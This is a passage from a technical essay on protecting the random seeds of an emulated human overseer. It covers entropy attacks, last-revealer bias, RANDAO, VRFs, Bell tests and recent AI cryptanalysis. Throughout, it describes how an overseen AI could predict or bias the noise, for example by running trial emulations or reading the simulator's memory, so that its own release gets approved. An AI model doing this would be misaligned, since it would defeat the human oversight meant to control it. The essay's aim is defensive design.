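An interval of 100 milliseconds leaves the AI little advantage in either case. It is less safe if the outcome depends on something quicker, such as whether the overseer notices a word at a glance. If that took half a second, the AI would know a fifth of the noise and could raise its chance of success to about 61 percent. Reseeding every 10 milliseconds would lower that to 39 percent and still need only 25.6 kilobits per simulated second.

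The AI would also have to work quickly. If the emulation runs at five times human speed, 100 simulated milliseconds last 20 real milliseconds. The AI would have to read the seed, run its forward model and send the request in that time, unless it could pause the emulation.

### The last contributor

If the builders don't trust any single source, they can hash several together. People often assume that an extra source can't hurt, because the result is unpredictable as long as one source is good. Daniel Bernstein showed why this is wrong in "Entropy Attacks!", a post on The cr.yp.to blog (2014). Suppose that x and y are honest random values and that the third source can see both. It can then:

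1. Pick a random value r.
2. Compute Hash(x, y, r).
3. Start again unless the result begins with 0000.
4. Submit r as its contribution.

Controlling four bits takes the attacker 16 tries on average, and controlling k bits takes about 2ᵏ. Running the result through another generator doesn't help, because the attacker can run each candidate through that generator before checking it. The attacker can also make the chosen bits follow a sequence that looks random to anyone without the attacker's secret key.

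Against an emulation, the attacker would replace the third step with a trial run, and start again unless the overseer approved. This is the same search for a favourable seed as before, but with a deadline. A ten-second trial takes two seconds at five times human speed. If the attacker has a minute between seeing the other shares and submitting its own, one copy of the emulation can test 30 values, which gives the attacker about 5 bits of choice. With a one-second deadline, the copy can't finish even one trial.

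Bernstein suggests reading the least trusted source first, so that it has nothing to react to, and making the hash slow to compute. Kelsey (2014), in *Entropy Attacks!*, gives the same advice about order for people who distrust Intel's generator, but adds that if the processor itself is malicious, it is probably impossible to get much security. A separate device is easier to contain, because if its only connection carries data outwards, it can't receive the other shares and adapt to them.

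Frequent reseeding makes a biased source more dangerous, because every new seed is another chance to influence the result. Brown makes the more general point in *Malicious Entropy Attacks* that a measure against prediction can weaken the defence against a malicious source. In the earlier card example, noise reversed the choice after 36 cards only 0.1 percent of the time. Suppose an attacker can test two seeds before each card and use the one that counts more against the correct answer. The lower of two draws from a bell curve averages 0.56 standard deviations below zero, which outweighs the 0.5 that each card adds. The chance of reversal rises to about 68 percent, and the attack takes 72 short trial runs. If the attacker could make only one such choice for the whole decision, the chance would only double, to about 0.3 percent.

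Bernstein's own answer is to collect randomness once, make one good 256-bit key, and derive everything else from it by a fixed calculation that others can check. This seems to conflict with changing the seed every 100 milliseconds, but an emulation can do both. A sealed device could hold a key K and compute the ith seed as:

seedᵢ = F(K, i)

Here F is a cryptographic function whose outputs reveal nothing about K. No new randomness enters during the run, so no source can bias the run after it starts. An AI that reads the simulator's memory finds only the current seed.

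### When someone refuses to reveal

To choose K or a shared seed fairly, several parties can each commit to a share and reveal it once all the commitments are public. The XOR of the shares is the seed. Nobody can change a share by then, but the last party to reveal can work out the seed first and withhold its share. If the others continue without that share, the last party has chosen between two seeds. For a request that the overseer approves 30 percent of the time, a choice of two seeds raises the chance of approval to 51 percent. Three colluding parties who reveal last can choose among eight seeds, which raises it to 94 percent.

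More rounds of messages reduce the bias a party can cause by quitting, but can't remove it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that in any two-party coin flip with r rounds, one party can bias the result by an amount on the order of 1/r by quitting at the right moment. Cutting the bias to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many rounds. Neither party knows the result at the start and both know it at the end, so some message in between must change what one party would conclude if the other disappeared, and a cheater can quit at that point. The limit also applies to larger groups if at least half the members may cheat, a case that *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* studies. drand avoids the limit by assuming that fewer members than its threshold are dishonest.

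Another solution is a delay function, a calculation that takes a known minimum time even on many processors at once. The parties publish their shares openly before a deadline, and the delay function computes the seed from them. If the function takes ten minutes and the deadline is one minute away, the last party can't learn the result in time to react to it. Cleve's argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that a cheater can learn the result before deciding whether to quit. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows that fair coin flipping is possible even if only one party is honest, and cites an earlier proof that any such method implies a delay function. The wait is acceptable before a major decision, but far too long for seeds that change ten times a second.

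On the Ethereum blockchain, participants can influence the random value by refusing to contribute to it. This value, RANDAO, decides which participants may add blocks and earn rewards. Time is divided into epochs of 32 slots, and the participant assigned to each slot mixes in a value determined by its private key. The participant can't try different values, but it can skip its turn, so an attacker who holds the last k slots of an epoch can choose among 2ᵏ results.

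*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) calculates the best strategy for such an attacker. An attacker with 20 percent of the stake (the money that participants lock up to take part) holds the last slot one time in five and the last two only one time in 25. It also loses a reward for every slot it skips. In a model where 40 percent of that reward passes to the next block, its share of all rewards rises from 20.0 to 20.7 percent. With 35 percent of the stake, its share rises to about 37 percent.

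An attacker who wants one specific outcome can do better. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* describes a strategy that gives a participant with 28 percent of the stake an average of 24 seeds to choose from, while skipping only about one slot. Observers often blame a few missed slots on network trouble, so the attack is hard to prove. If an outcome normally has a 1 percent chance, at least one of 24 seeds would produce it 21 percent of the time.

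Alpturer and colleagues found that fines for skipping the final slots can make honesty the best strategy, at least for attackers with 5 to 10 percent of the stake. Fines deter people who are after money, but an AI that wanted its own release approved might be willing to lose any deposit.

An emulation's builders have a simpler option, because they don't need the process to be equally fair to both sides. They can make a request fail if any share is missing. A party that wants approval then gains nothing by withholding its share, as long as it can't resubmit the request with new shares. A party that opposes the request could still block it by withholding a share, which would be a nuisance but much safer than a forced approval.

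### Combining a secret with a beacon

The builders could get most of the benefits of both kinds of source by mixing a secret key with a public pulse:

seedᵢ = Hash(K ‖ R ‖ i)

The custodian of K publishes a commitment to it, and the AI submits its request, before the pulse R appears. The custodian can't search for a K that produces a desired seed because R doesn't exist yet, and the beacon's operator can't search for such an R without knowing K. The AI can read R but can't compute the seeds from it alone. If K leaks, the AI can predict the draws but still can't choose them, and if each new pulse replaces R, it can predict them only until the next pulse. To select a seed, someone would need to control both sources or get their operators to collude.

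### Who makes the device and guards the cable

The custodian should have no stake in the request, which rules out both the overseen AI and the company that trained it. The device that holds K could combine noise from generators built by two companies with no business ties, since a dishonest manufacturer can weaken a generator without leaving visible traces. The device should also be kept off any network that the AI administers, and its numbers should not be stored in a file on the simulator's computer before use, as the quantum numbers were in the test by You and colleagues.

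If the device numbers and signs every seed, the receiver will notice if anyone replaces one in transit. Anyone who intercepts a signed seed can still read it unless it is also encrypted, and encryption hides it only until it reaches the simulator's memory.

The device must also prevent anyone from collecting seeds early. If it released them on a fixed schedule, an AI could pause the emulation and collect seeds that the overseer hadn't reached yet. Instead, the device could release each seed only after receiving a hash of all the spikes in the previous interval. At the earlier estimate of 0.7 terabytes of spikes per simulated second, that means hashing 70 gigabytes for every 100 simulated milliseconds, or about 3.5 megabytes on each of 20,000 chips. An operator who used the seeds for a secret trial run would have to submit hashes of that trial's spikes. If the real run then went differently,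 its spikes would not match those hashes.

Even perfect seeds can be useless if the simulator discards part of them. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty change to the Linux system Debian left its encryption software with only about 32,000 possible starting points. The software still gathered randomness, but almost none of it reached the generator.

Testers could look for this fault by feeding the simulator many different seeds and comparing the first few draws. If the generator had only 32,000 real starting points, two of about 210 seeds would probably give identical draws. With four billion starting points, the same test would need about 77,000 seeds, which would still take little computing because nobody has to run the brain. A stronger check is to replay the run from the custodian's own copy of the seeds, using a generator that other programmers wrote.

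Outsiders can repeat this check only after the custodian reveals K, which lets anyone compute every seed that depends on it. The custodian therefore needs a new key for each decision, and outsiders can't verify a seed while the overseer is still thinking.

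## Randomness that comes with a proof

A verifiable random function, or VRF, would remove that delay. It is a keyed function whose output looks random and comes with a proof that it is the only correct output for its input. Auditors could use the proof to check each seed while the overseer was still thinking, without learning anything about the next seed.

Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, in *Verifiable random functions*, described the idea in 1999. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, later wrote a public specification, RFC 9381. A VRF consists of three algorithms:

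- Key generation produces a secret key and a matching public key.
- Evaluation takes the secret key and an input, and returns an output and a proof.
- Verification takes the public key, the input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

The output must be pseudorandom, meaning that someone who has seen the outputs and proofs for other inputs still can't tell a new output from a random number. It must also be unique. Brakerski, Goldwasser and colleagues explain in *Weak Verifiable Random Functions* that the public key commits its owner to every value of the function, and that even a dishonestly made key should not allow proofs of two different values for the same input.

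An ordinary digital signature might not be unique. The security company NCC Group notes that typical signature schemes can involve some randomness. A custodian who could sign "interval 7" in many valid ways could try several signatures and use whichever gave the seed they preferred.

### The elliptic-curve version

The custodian picks a secret number a and publishes A = aB, where B is a fixed point on the curve. To produce the output for interval i, the custodian:

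1. Hashes i to a point H on the curve.
2. Computes V = aH. The hash of V is the output.
3. Picks a fresh secret number t and computes tB and tH.
4. Hashes A, H, V, tB and tH together to get a number c, called the challenge.
5. Computes s = t + ca, and publishes V, c and s as the proof.

The auditor computes sB − cA, which should equal tB, and sH − cV, which should equal tH. If hashing the two results with A, H and V gives c again, the custodian must have used the same a for V as for the public key.

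The toy numbers from the Dual_EC_DRBG example can illustrate this. Powers again replace curve points, and each power is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The base is 2 and the secret key is 7, so the public key is 2⁷ = 13. If interval 1 hashes to 6, the custodian computes 6⁷ = 3 and hashes the 3 to get the seed. With t = 4, the two extra values are 2⁴ = 16 and 6⁴ = 8. If the challenge is 5, then s = 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which the custodian can reduce to 6 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.

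The auditor receives 3, 5 and 6, then finds the number that gives 2⁶ when multiplied by 13⁵, which is 16, and the number that gives 6⁶ when multiplied by 3⁵, which is 8. These are the custodian's two extra values, so the hash gives 5 again and the auditor accepts.

If the custodian had replaced the 3 with another power of 2, both equations could hold for only one value of the challenge. The custodian can't choose the challenge, because it is a hash of everything else. The real version has 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, far too many for the custodian to keep trying until the right one comes up.

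### Who holds the key

In an emulation, a device outside the overseen AI's reach would hold a and compute:

seedᵢ = VRF(a, R ‖ i)

R is a beacon value published after the AI submits its request. The device delivers each seed just before the simulator needs it. Anyone with the proof can compute the seed, so the device should add the proof to the public log only after the interval ends. A proof takes 80 bytes on one of the standard curves. With a new seed every 100 milliseconds, ten simulated minutes need 6,000 proofs, or 480 kilobytes.

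The builders couldn't use a VRF for every draw. If each evaluation took a tenth of a millisecond, 10¹⁴ draws would occupy ten billion processor cores for a second. A cryptographic generator would still have to expand the seeds into individual draws.

If the AI held the key, it could predict every seed as soon as R appeared, though it couldn't change any. All the proofs would be valid, so nothing in the log would look wrong.

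Without R in the formula, an AI that only chose the key could still do harm. It could generate one key after another, run the emulation with each key's seeds, and keep a key that led to approval. This takes as many trial runs as searching for a seed. *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, by Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues, notes that the 1999 definition doesn't guarantee fairness when somebody generates keys maliciously. The paper studies the unbiasable VRF, a stricter kind that Giunta and Stewart proposed in 2024 to deal with this.

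A secret key of zero is a crude example. It makes V the same point for every input, so every interval gets the same seed and the brain's noise repeats every 100 milliseconds. RFC 9381 includes an optional test for such keys, which the builders should always run.

They should also make the custodian publish the public key before R appears, as with the secret key K in the previous section, so that nobody can search for a key that produces the numbers they want.

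To avoid trusting one custodian, the builders could split the key. Dodis (2002), in *Efficient Construction of (Distributed) Verifiable Random Functions*, proposed VRFs that several holders evaluate together. The drand example from the previous section shows how this can work on a curve. The key was 5, and the first two members held 8 and 11. They can compute 8H and 11H separately, and anyone can combine the results:

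2 × 8H − 11H = 5H

This is the same V that the full key would give, but nobody has had to assemble the key. Each holder can attach a proof that they used their share correctly.

Signal delay limits how far the holders can be from the device. At five times human speed, 100 simulated milliseconds last 20 real ones, in which light travels about 4,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If the device has to wait for the previous interval's spikes before asking for the next seed, the request and reply must both fit in that time, so no holder can be more than about 2,000 kilometres away, even with no time allowed for computing. Holders on different continents would need longer intervals or a slower emulation.

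### From an honest seed to an honest draw

A valid VRF proof shows that the seed was generated correctly, but not that the simulator used it correctly. Dishonest software could log the correct seed and then use another, or alter a few draws afterwards. Auditors could catch this by replaying the simulation, but they would need the brain's complete state, which amounts to a copy of the person. A proof of correct computation could keep that state private, but would take more computation than replay.

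The operator writes the computation as a long list of equations. For one synapse, these would cover the generator's scrambling steps and the comparison between the draw and the release probability. The operator then encodes all the intermediate values as polynomials and commits to them. The auditor asks for the polynomials' values at a few random points and checks that the equations hold there.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is 2²⁰ (about a million) and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false polynomial passes one check with a probability of at most 2²⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰⁸. The operator usually derives the points from a hash of the commitment, and so can produce the proof without waiting for the auditor. With extra random masking, the answers reveal nothing else about the computation.

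Privacy researchers have used proofs to prevent cheating with random noise. A statistics office may add noise to a published count to hide whether a particular person is in the data. A dishonest office could shift the count and blame the noise. Biswas and Cormode address this in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) by building the noise from many coin flips. For each flip, the office first commits to a secret bit v and proves that it is 0 or 1. The office and the checker then generate a public random bit b together. The flip is v XOR b, so the office can't control it and the checker doesn't learn it. Finally, the office reveals only the noisy count and proves that it used these flips.

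An emulation rarely needs this exact method, because the emulation's random draws can become public after the decision. A later paper, *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025), describes a more suitable method, which also proves that the program converted uniform random numbers into the right distribution. A supplier of brain-simulation software could tamper with that conversion.

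Cost rules out proving every draw. StarkWare, a company that makes proof systems for blockchains, reported in 2024 that its software could prove over 500,000 hashes a second on an ordinary four-core processor, using a hash designed to be cheap to prove. If each draw needed one such hash, the number of machines required to keep up with an emulation running at human speed would be:

| Draws per simulated second | Machines at 500,000 hashes a second | Machines if proving became 1,000 times faster |
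|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (low estimate for synapses) | 200 million | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 billion | 2 million |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ (NEST's estimate) | 8 billion | 8 million |

These figures leave out the neurons' voltages and everything else the simulator computes.

Proofs for a sample of neurons look more realistic. A brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses has about 1,200 synapses per neuron, so each neuron needs roughly 1,200 to 2,300 draws per simulated second for transmitter release. One machine could prove the draws for a few hundred neurons in real time. Auditors could choose the neurons after the run and check them without seeing the rest of the brain, but they would often miss tampering limited to a few neurons.

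### What a Bell test certifies

All the proofs so far assume that somebody generated the key or seed unpredictably. A Bell test can certify that unpredictability from the behaviour of two devices, even if a dishonest company built them.

It works like a game. A referee sends each device a random question, 0 or 1, and each device has to answer 0 or 1 before any signal could pass between them. They win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

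Suppose the maker programmed all the answers in advance. To win every time, the first device's answer to 0 must match both of the second device's answers, so those two are equal. The first device's answer to 1 must match the second's answer to 0, so it also matches the second's answer to 1, but the devices have to give different answers when both are asked 1. Any fixed plan therefore fails for at least one of the four pairs of questions and wins at most 75 percent of the time. Devices that share entangled particles can win up to about 85.4 percent of the time.

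A win rate above 75 percent also limits how well anybody could have predicted the answers. If the devices win a share w of the rounds, the best possible chance of guessing one device's answer is:

P(guess) ≤ ½ + ½·√(2 − (4w − 2)²)

| Rounds won | Best chance of guessing an answer | Unpredictability per round |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 100 percent | 0 bits |
| 80 percent | 87 percent | 0.19 bits |
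| 85 percent | 60 percent | 0.74 bits |
| 85.4 percent | 50 percent | 1 bit |

In experiments with photons, the win rate is only slightly above 75 percent, partly because detectors miss some photons, so the CURBy beacon needs millions of rounds to produce one 512-bit pulse of random bits. Kavuri and colleagues, who described the beacon's experiment in *Nature* in 2025, certify that each pulse is uniform to within an error of about 2⁻⁶⁴. The beacon averages 186 pulses a day, or about 1.1 bits a second. An emulation running at human speed would need over 2,000 times as much to get a new 256-bit seed every 100 milliseconds. CURBy could still supply R, or a private version of the experiment could supply the custodian's key.

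The certificate holds only if the devices can't communicate during a round and the questions are independent of the devices. It doesn't protect against an AI that reads the results after the measurement, and neither does the proof for the stored quantum numbers in the language-model experiment.

### Random bits from a quantum computer

The other *Nature* experiment of 2025, *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), needed only one device, a 56-qubit quantum computer that the researchers used over the internet without having to trust its operator. A client sent it randomly chosen quantum circuits and asked for a measurement from each. Each circuit makes some results more likely than others, and the client scored the answers by:

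score = 2ⁿ · (average probability of the returned results) − 1

Here n is the number of qubits. For example, two qubits might have four possible results with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Blind guessing gives an average probability of 0.25 and a score of 0. An honest quantum computer averages 0.365 and scores 0.46.

A cheat that always returned the likeliest result would score 1 without any randomness. But it would first have to calculate the probabilities, which takes an ordinary computer far too long for a large circuit, so the client sets a deadline. In the experiment, the quantum computer took about 2.2 seconds per circuit, including communication.

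The team collected 30,010 results and certified 71,313 bits of randomness, again about 1.1 bits per second of running time. Checking the scores was much harder than producing the results. The team used several supercomputers that together performed 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and checked only a sample of the circuits. The guarantee applies to a limited class of attackers with realistic computing power. A follow-up in late 2025 used a 98-qubit machine and revealed the measurement settings only at the last moment, which left a cheat about 30 milliseconds to calculate.

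This method suits lotteries better than it suits an emulated overseer. According to the 2025 paper, people in a lottery may not trust one another and need to know that somebody generated a number on demand. If the overseen AI ran the quantum computer, it would see the bits before the client did, so the client would have to mix them with a secret key. An AI that discovered a much faster way to simulate quantum circuits could also fake the test.

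### When the AI is good at breaking codes

Most of these defences depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An overseen AI might be better at solving them than any human, and AI systems made real progress against cryptography in 2026.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with a Claude model. The first improved on earlier attacks against a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. The second weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the second attack cut the work needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million, and the model took roughly 60 hours to develop and verify it. HAWK's larger versions remain impractical to break, and neither attack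 affects systems in use.

At the end of November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The new US standards for encryption and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them more efficient. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices in a time of about:

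n^O(log n)

Here n is the size of each structured block, and the number of blocks stays fixed. Earlier attacks took exponential time, which grows much faster for large n. The standards use n = 256. The O notation omits constants that make the real exponent far larger than log₂ n. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be alarming. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that even for the smallest versions of the standards the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer operations, and even those are infeasible.

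The result therefore doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and its other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. But CIRG expects somebody to improve the quantum attack soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These rely on another AI result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

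A warning two days later may matter more for a VRF. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that the NSA's guidance describes no algorithm as broken or weakened. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a discovery that was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work, but it would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

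The NSA told operators to look for certain algorithms, including pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves, and most 256-bit elliptic curves. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is more cautious, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the alternatives it now recommends. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure.

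If Valsorda is right, the problem for an emulation is serious. The elliptic-curve VRFs in RFC 9381 use the curves P-256 and edwards25519, both of which he suspects. The drand beacon uses pairings. The builders can plan for the worst case without knowing who is right.

| Defence | What it assumes | What the AI gains if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve VRF | Nobody can find a from A = aB | All the custodian's future seeds |
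| drand beacon | The same kind of problem on a pairing curve | Future beacon values |
| AES-based generator | Nobody can predict AES output without the key | Later draws, if it sees earlier ones |
| Commitments | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | The ability to change files after committing |
| Bell test | Quantum physics and isolated devices | Advance knowledge of the results |
| Quantum-computer test | Nobody can simulate the circuits before the deadline | Fake "random" bits of its choice |

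Breaking the curve would let the AI predict seeds but not replace them. A false VRF proof passes only if the hash happens to output a challenge that fits it, and knowing *a* doesn't make that more likely, so uniqueness depends on the hash.

The builders can also keep the public key from the AI, since an attack on the curve starts from that key. The custodian could publish only a hash of the key before the run, then release the key and the proofs once the seeds were no longer useful. Outsiders would again have to wait until the end to check the seeds, although a few isolated auditors could check them during the run.

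Switching to a newer standard isn't a simple fix. ML-DSA allows many valid signatures on the same message, so hashing one doesn't give a unique value. The RSA version of the VRF avoids elliptic curves, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. But if the RSA key is generated dishonestly, the same input can have several valid outputs.

### A proof made only of hashes

An emulation probably doesn't need a full VRF for a single decision, because the builders know in advance that they will need, say, 6,000 seeds in a fixed order. The custodian can pick a secret value s₆₀₀₀ and hash it again and again:

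sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(sᵢ)

After 6,000 steps this gives s₀, which the custodian publishes before the AI submits its request. During the run, the custodian reveals s₁, s₂ and so on, and auditors hash each value to check that it gives the previous one. Nobody but the custodian can work out the next value, because anyone else would have to reverse the hash. The seed for interval i is Hash(sᵢ ‖ R ‖ i), where R is the beacon value, as before.

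This relies only on the hash function, which the commitments already require, and the whole chain takes milliseconds to compute. Some blockchain developers prefer hashes for similar reasons. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake saw the lattice results as support for Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely only on hashes.

A VRF is still better for an overseer who handles many conversations at once, because it can produce seeds in any order and never runs out. Its secret key is also easier to split among several holders so that the system keeps working when some are absent. With hash chains, several custodians could each keep a chain and hash their current values together to make the seed. The AI would then have to learn every custodian's next value to predict the seed, but the emulation would have to pause if any custodian stopped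 responding.
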